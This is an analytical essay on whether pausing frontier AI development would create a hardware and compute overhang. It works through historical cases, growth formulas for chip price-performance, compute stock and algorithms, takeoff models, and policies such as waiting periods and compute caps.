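A ban would also dispel the excitement that attracts venture capital and talented people to a new technology. Capital might return quickly once the ban ended, but people who had chosen other careers would return more slowly. This applies more to AI start-ups than to chipmakers, which already have revenue and other customers. But chipmakers would still hesitate to spend billions on a fab for customers who might never be able to use its chips.

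Carlsmith prefers rules that let developers move to the next level of capability once they meet a safety standard, and argues against picturing restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Under such rules, investors would need to estimate how soon developers could meet the standard. Chip research could then depend on progress in AI safety, a link missing from all the models described earlier.

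### Overhang in other technologies

AI Impacts searched 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries on costs and production, covering several hundred graphs, and found no good historical example of overhang. A good example would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because the technology's inputs had improved.

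The closest case is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend and soon stalled again. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the pause in racing did not slow the engines' development. The case suggests that some overhang can build up when other customers pay for the input, so it fits a narrow cap on final training runs better than a ban on all frontier research.

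Other cases are harder to interpret. Optical cables have a graph of the right shape, but the pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three design changes at once. AI Impacts found no usable cost data for alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that production costs fell suddenly, but changed habits could also explain the decline.

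Safety rules made nuclear reactors more expensive after the 1960s. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could bring construction costs back to their 1960s level, a fall of about 90%. They do not expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now. This fits the view that progress stops when the activity behind it stops, but it is only evidence about expectations, because governments have not removed the rules.

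AI Impacts concludes that progress after an AI pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump ahead. It searched several hundred graphs, but the evidence is weaker than that number might suggest. A fair test needs a pause with an outside cause, a complete end to the restriction, and inputs that kept improving, and few of the cases meet all three conditions. The result also depends on how much of the input's market the paused activity made up, and AI makes up a large share of the market for chips.

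Critics of the search have proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a better example. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers limited the size of their warships and scrapped dozens of large ones. The treaty system lapsed in 1936. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and added more than two dozen by 1945. Aircraft had meanwhile improved greatly, so each new carrier was also more powerful.

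The number of ships is poor evidence of overhang, because the war would have caused a building boom with or without the treaties. Records of total tonnage are also inconclusive. Among the great powers, they seem to show catch-up growth only for the United States and perhaps Italy, and they may be wrong by more than a factor of two.

The aircraft are more relevant to AI because they correspond roughly to chips, which other customers would keep buying, while carriers correspond roughly to training runs, which a treaty would limit. The naval limits also encouraged navies to get more out of each permitted ton, and the United States developed better technology to do so. A cap on training FLOP would similarly encourage AI developers to pay for ways to get more out of each permitted operation. That could keep some hardware research going, though not necessarily the kind that increases FLOP per dollar.

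## Calculating how much unused compute a pause leaves

Once a forecaster has decided how a pause affects chip purchases and research budgets, the size of the hardware overhang follows mostly by multiplication. The largest training run after a pause can exceed the largest one before it because chips have become cheaper, because the world has installed more of them, because developers devote a larger share of them to one run, or because better algorithms get more out of each FLOP:

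jump in effective compute = h × q × s × a

Here h is the growth in FLOP per dollar, q is the growth in the compute stock beyond what h explains, s is the growth in the share of the stock's yearly output that one run uses, and a is the growth in algorithmic efficiency. The stock's size in FLOP already reflects better chips, so if FLOP per dollar grew tenfold and the stock grew 20-fold, q is 2. Multiplying 10 by 20 would count the better chips twice.

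The forecaster then has to estimate how fast developers could use each part, because a hundredfold increase spread over ten years is slower than recent progress.

### Ten years of chip research on a smaller budget

Suppose FLOP per dollar is growing at a continuous rate of 27.5% a year when the pause begins. Annual research spending moves at once to a fraction k of its old level and stays there. On a fixed trend, k has no effect, and after t years

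h = e^(0.275t)

Under the research law that Davidson and Epoch AI use,

h = (1 + 0.275 × φ × k^λ × t)^(1/φ)

*GATE* sets φ to 0.0769 and λ to 0.14 by default. If spending halves, k^λ is 0.908, and after ten years the bracket comes to 1.192. Raising that to the power 13 (1/0.0769) gives a 9.8-fold gain. The table repeats the calculation for other spending cuts and parameters, ignoring any ceiling on price-performance. These figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from published model runs.

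| Rule | λ | r | Spending constant | Spending halved | Spending cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | none | none | 16× | 16× | 16× |
| GATE's defaults | 0.14 | 1.8 | 12× | 9.8× | 6.4× |
| GATE's λ, Davidson's r | 0.14 | 5.2 | 14× | 11× | 7.0× |
| Intermediate λ | 0.4 | 5.2 | 12× | 6.9× | 2.9× |
| Davidson's rule | 1 | 5.2 | 9.1× | 3.4× | 1.3× |
| Davidson's λ, GATE's r | 1 | 1.8 | 5.3× | 2.8× | 1.3× |

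GATE and Davidson's rule both make hardware progress endogenous, but they use different values of λ, so when research spending halves, GATE's result is closer to the fixed trend's than to Davidson's. A 90% cut lowers the initial growth rate from 27.5% to 20% a year if λ is 0.14, but to less than 3% if λ is 1. After a deep cut, r has little effect. Raising it from 1.8 to 5.2 changes the last column from 6.4 to 7.0 if λ is 0.14 and leaves it at 1.3 if λ is 1. Knowing that a model is endogenous is therefore little help in working out what it predicts for a pause unless the reader also knows its λ.

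The column for constant spending is the only one that λ does not affect, because k is 1 there and so k^λ is 1 for any λ. The figures in that column differ because they use different values of φ.

Neither a λ of 0.14 nor a λ of 1 is very plausible for a deep cut. With a λ of 0.14, an industry that spent 1% of its old research budget would still improve price-performance by 14% a year at first. On GATE's figures, that 1% would be $1 billion, and Nvidia alone spent more than ten times as much in 2024. A λ of 1 understates progress in the early years, because chips already in development would still come to market. If those chips delayed the effect of a 90% cut by two years, the ten-year gain under Davidson's rule would be about twofold instead of 1.3-fold. Ceilings matter less over this period. GATE's default ceiling would reduce its 12-fold gain to about 9.5-fold.

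The differences are small in a one-year pause. FLOP per dollar rises 1.32-fold on the fixed trend. If research spending halves, it rises 1.28-fold under GATE's defaults and 1.15-fold under Davidson's rule. If spending falls by 90%, it rises 1.22-fold and 1.03-fold respectively. The widest gap, between the fixed trend and Davidson's rule after a 90% cut, is 28%, and the chips already in development would close most of it.

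A formula in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* converts these gains into time by dividing the gap in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, by the orders of magnitude gained each year. Effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year in Cotra's forecast, and by 0.26 after training budgets reach their cap. At those rates, the 16-fold gain on the fixed trend equals 3.3 to 4.6 years of progress. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, the same gain from ten years of cheaper chips equals only 14 months.

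### From cheaper chips to a larger stock

Cheaper chips add to the overhang only if someone buys them. In GATE's equation for the compute stock, purchases add capacity at the current FLOP per dollar and 30% of the stock wears out each year. Buyers were recently adding about 122% of the stock a year, as in the earlier calculation for a production cap. If they spend a constant fraction m of that amount during the pause, and the stock starts at 1, then

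yearly change in stock = 1.22 × m × h(t) − 0.3 × stock

The next table solves this for ten years. In the two columns with a research law, research spending halves.

| Chip purchases, in dollars | Fixed trend | GATE's defaults | Davidson's rule | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33× | 23× | 9.8× | 3.9× |
| Halved | 17× | 12× | 5.0× | 2.0× |
| Cut by three-quarters | 8.3× | 5.8× | 2.5× | 1.0× |

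If purchases halve, q is about 1.1 on the fixed trend and 1.5 under Davidson's rule, so nearly all the growth in the stock comes from better chips. The last column shows how much the stock would grow if chips stopped improving. It would still double with spending halved, because purchases before the pause were far above the replacement level.

After a one-year pause, the stock of compute has grown 2.0-fold if buyers keep spending as before and 1.35-fold if they spend half as much. If spending continues as before but chips stop improving, the stock still grows 1.8-fold. Modelling a one-year pause therefore requires more care with chip spending than with the research equation.

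The average installed chip is also older than the chips on sale. If purchases are steady and hardware follows the fixed trend, the installed stock provides about half as many FLOP per dollar of its original price as new chips do. To get the full benefit of ten years' progress, developers would have to buy new hardware after the pause and then wait for factories and data centres.

### One training run's share

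A developer can also make a training run larger by taking chips from other work. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to cloud companies and other users, and Google DeepMind probably uses slightly less than half of Google's total.

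Suppose one developer has a million H100-equivalents and puts half of them into a single training run for six months, at a third of peak speed. The run would use 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 26 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. This 26-fold gap is larger than the gain from ten years of cheaper chips on the fixed trend.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that a company could use 10% to 40% of the world's supply of compute for a training run of two to nine months. GATE cites a 2023 estimate that the world's chips could perform 10²⁹ FLOP a year, which is now clearly too low. Even at that rate, such runs would be 6 to 100 times as large as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

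Developers could already use this room if they thought a bigger run was worth the money, so a forecaster who counts all of it in the overhang from a pause attributes to the pause something that already exists. But without a pause, developers might use the room gradually. If the largest run's share of the world's AI chips tripled each year, as Davidson assumes after wake-up, a 26-fold increase would take about three years. A three-year pause could delay that whole increase, which developers could then make all at once when the pause ended.

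Some of the extra compute would also raise capabilities during the pause, if the rules let developers run existing models freely. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. GATE represents this as

equivalent training compute = training compute × (extra inference)^(1/m)

where m here is GATE's exchange rate between the two kinds of compute, 2 by default. Using 100 times as much inference on a task is then worth a tenfold larger training run. If developers spent a 17-fold larger stock entirely on longer reasoning, it would be worth about a fourfold larger run. GATE also limits how far inference can stand in for training, because a model that is too small for a task won't manage it however long it runs. Still, part of the benefit of more chips would arrive over the course of the pause and not in a rush at its end.

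### Algorithms when compute stops growing

How much algorithms add to the jump depends on what the pause forbids. If governments cap the size of training runs but allow research, developers can use each better algorithm in their next permitted model, so most of the gain arrives during the pause. Only the gains from techniques that need a run above the cap are delayed until the pause ends. If governments ban new frontier models but allow research, all the gains are delayed. If they ban the research too, a stays close to 1.

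These cases differ greatly. Algorithms that double in efficiency every year improve about 1,000-fold in ten years, far more than anything in the hardware tables. But researchers need compute for experiments, so a pause that limits compute would probably slow their progress.

In AI Futures Project's model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, AI that could replace a company's coding staff arrived in 2030, and superintelligence followed 1.33 years later. When the modellers stopped all growth in training and experimental compute at the start of 2027, the coding AI arrived in 2039, and superintelligence followed well over five years later. The wait for the coding AI, counted from 2027, grew from three years to twelve. AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so the fourfold slowdown is more useful than the dates.

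On a logarithmic scale, about half of the slowdown comes from training runs that no longer grow, and the rest comes from slower research. The modellers estimate that ten times as much experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundredfold increase in human coders makes it only two or three times as productive. Given how fast each input was growing, experimental compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. Without growth in experimental compute, algorithmic progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first twelve years.

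At half speed, algorithms that would have doubled in efficiency every year improve 32-fold in ten years instead of 1,000-fold. This difference is larger than the 12-fold difference between the fixed trend and Davidson's rule after a 90% cut in chip research. For a long pause, the assumption about experimental compute can therefore matter more than the assumption about chip prices. The two assumptions are connected, because a pause that let researchers use a growing stock of ever cheaper chips would slow algorithmic progress much less.

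The effect depends heavily on when compute stops growing. If it stops in 2029 instead of 2027, automated coding arrives in March 2031, about a year late. By 2029 developers already have most of the compute they need, and they can keep using it after the halt. The step from automated coding to superintelligence still takes four years, three times as long as without the halt. Because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger.

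### How fast developers could use the jump

Owners can switch existing chips to a training run within weeks if they are willing to turn customers away and the chips are close enough together to be used in one run. The run takes months, and getting new chips takes even longer.

In *Cruxes for overhang*, written for AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether a leading laboratory could quickly carry out a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP without wasting most of the extra compute. Developers learn from each increase in scale, so the run would go better if they had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Stein-Perlman does not know how much better, but suggests considering how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute.

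Suppose each training run uses at most ten times the compute of the last and takes six months. After a ten-year pause with chip purchases and the research budget at half their old levels, the stock of compute has grown 17-fold on the fixed trend and fivefold under Davidson's rule. Using more chips in one run allows a further 26-fold increase, so the largest run could grow about 430-fold on the fixed trend or 130-fold under Davidson's rule. In both cases, developers would need three runs, or 18 months, to reach that size.

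At the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, the same increases would take 3.8 and 3.0 years. Training compute would therefore grow two to two and a half times as fast as it has recently. Most of the speedup comes from room to scale up that existed before the pause. The hardware assumption changes the stock by a factor of more than three but changes the speed of growth by only about a quarter.

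Progress could be much faster if AI took over the research at this point, a case Maxime Riché examines in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. In the model, an explosive takeoff begins when training budget multiplied by FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency reaches the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP. Each of the three has a fixed amount of room left to grow. Because the takeoff threshold is also fixed, less algorithmic progress before takeoff requires larger budgets or better chips to reach it.

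In Riché's model, algorithms have the most room to improve, and AI researchers can use that room fastest. A pause that holds back algorithms while budgets and chips advance therefore makes takeoff faster once it begins. Larger training runs also speed up takeoff, because a developer can use the same chips to run AI researchers as soon as training ends. In the model, a training budget 100 times larger leaves enough chips to run ten times as many AI researchers, which together do about three times as much research.

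The published simulations vary investment and do not include a pause. When training budgets use up their room to grow three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year, or from 24 to 52 if the effect of having more AI researchers is included. Riché argues that a pause in algorithmic research would have a similar effect. Riché chose some of the parameters arbitrarily, describes the numbers as illustrative, and warns that the model probably exaggerates the benefit of running more AI researchers.

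The result also depends on the assumption that hardware progress is exogenous. Before takeoff, chips in the model use up a fixed percentage of their remaining room for improvement each year, regardless of AI research. If a pause also reduced chip research and training budgets, it would delay progress in hardware and spending as well as algorithms. Takeoff would then start later, but with a balance of compute and algorithms closer to the one without a pause, so the pause would add less to its speed. Riché's argument is strongest for a pause that stops algorithmic research but doesn't affect the chip industry.

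Davidson objected, in a comment on the post, that the room for larger training budgets depends on what fraction of the world's AI chips the largest run uses, so it doubles every couple of years as spending on chip production grows. Davidson argued that using the room early gives it less time to grow, which Riché's model leaves out. By the same reasoning, a pause looks worse if chip purchases continue, because the room keeps growing while nobody uses it. If purchases fall by three-quarters and chips stop improving, the stock of chips stops growing, and so does the room.

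### Back to the old path, or only to the old rate

An overhang is dangerous only if progress after the pause makes up for lost time. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple possibilities. Capabilities might catch up to where they would have been without the pause, or progress might continue at its old rate from where it stopped, so that a two-year pause delays everything by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere in between but does not know where.

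At the end of a ten-year pause, chip prices on the fixed trend are exactly where they would have been without the pause. If research spending is halved, prices are at the level the old trend would have reached after 8.3 years under GATE's defaults, or after 4.4 years under Davidson's rule. If spending is cut by 90%, the figures are 6.7 years and one year, respectively.

Restoring the budget closes the remaining gap only slowly. Under Davidson's rule, FLOP per dollar is 2.7 times lower after ten years of half spending than after ten years of constant spending. If spending then returns to its old level, the gap is still a factor of two a decade later. FLOP per dollar grows a little faster during that decade than it would have without the cut, because researchers have not yet used up the easier improvements.

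Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the modelling slightly underestimates this figure. If progress had resumed at its old rate, dangerous capabilities would have arrived the full six weeks later, so the estimate implies that Anthropic makes up about 94% of the lost time.

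Chip prices explain little of this catch-up, since FLOP per dollar rises by only about 3% in six weeks on the fixed trend. The estimate is good evidence that postponing one training run achieves little by itself, but it does not show that developers would catch up after a pause that also stopped research.

Repeated delays have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four weeks. With the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses AI Futures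 Project's latest takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Limiting compute for capabilities research has a much larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies use at most 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Companies would use the freed chips to serve customers and do safety research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the cap. If the cap ended suddenly, that company could increase its compute for capabilities research more than fourfold within weeks, even without new chips. Larsen and Dean want governments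 to use the year to agree on a more durable policy.

Stein-Perlman points out that rapid catch-up requires both spare compute and a limit that ends suddenly or that developers can evade. A limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's progress frightens the government into repealing it. Other policies need not create an overhang. For example, a tax that made compute more expensive would reduce the number of chips available later as well as now.

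A pause could still be worthwhile even if it left a large overhang. Stein-Perlman asks how much worse two years of no progress followed by a sudden jump would be than the same progress spread over the two years. Much of the most useful safety research may need models close to the dangerous ones, and a jump leaves less time to study them. But a long pause gives governments and researchers years they would not otherwise have had.

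A government can also keep the pause and avoid most of the jump by raising the limit gradually. In the ten-year example, developers could increase the largest training run 430-fold in 18 months. If the limit instead rose fivefold a year, which is no faster than recent growth, the same increase would take almost four years. The government would have to enforce the limit throughout that period, and a larger stock of chips would make a secret training run harder to find.
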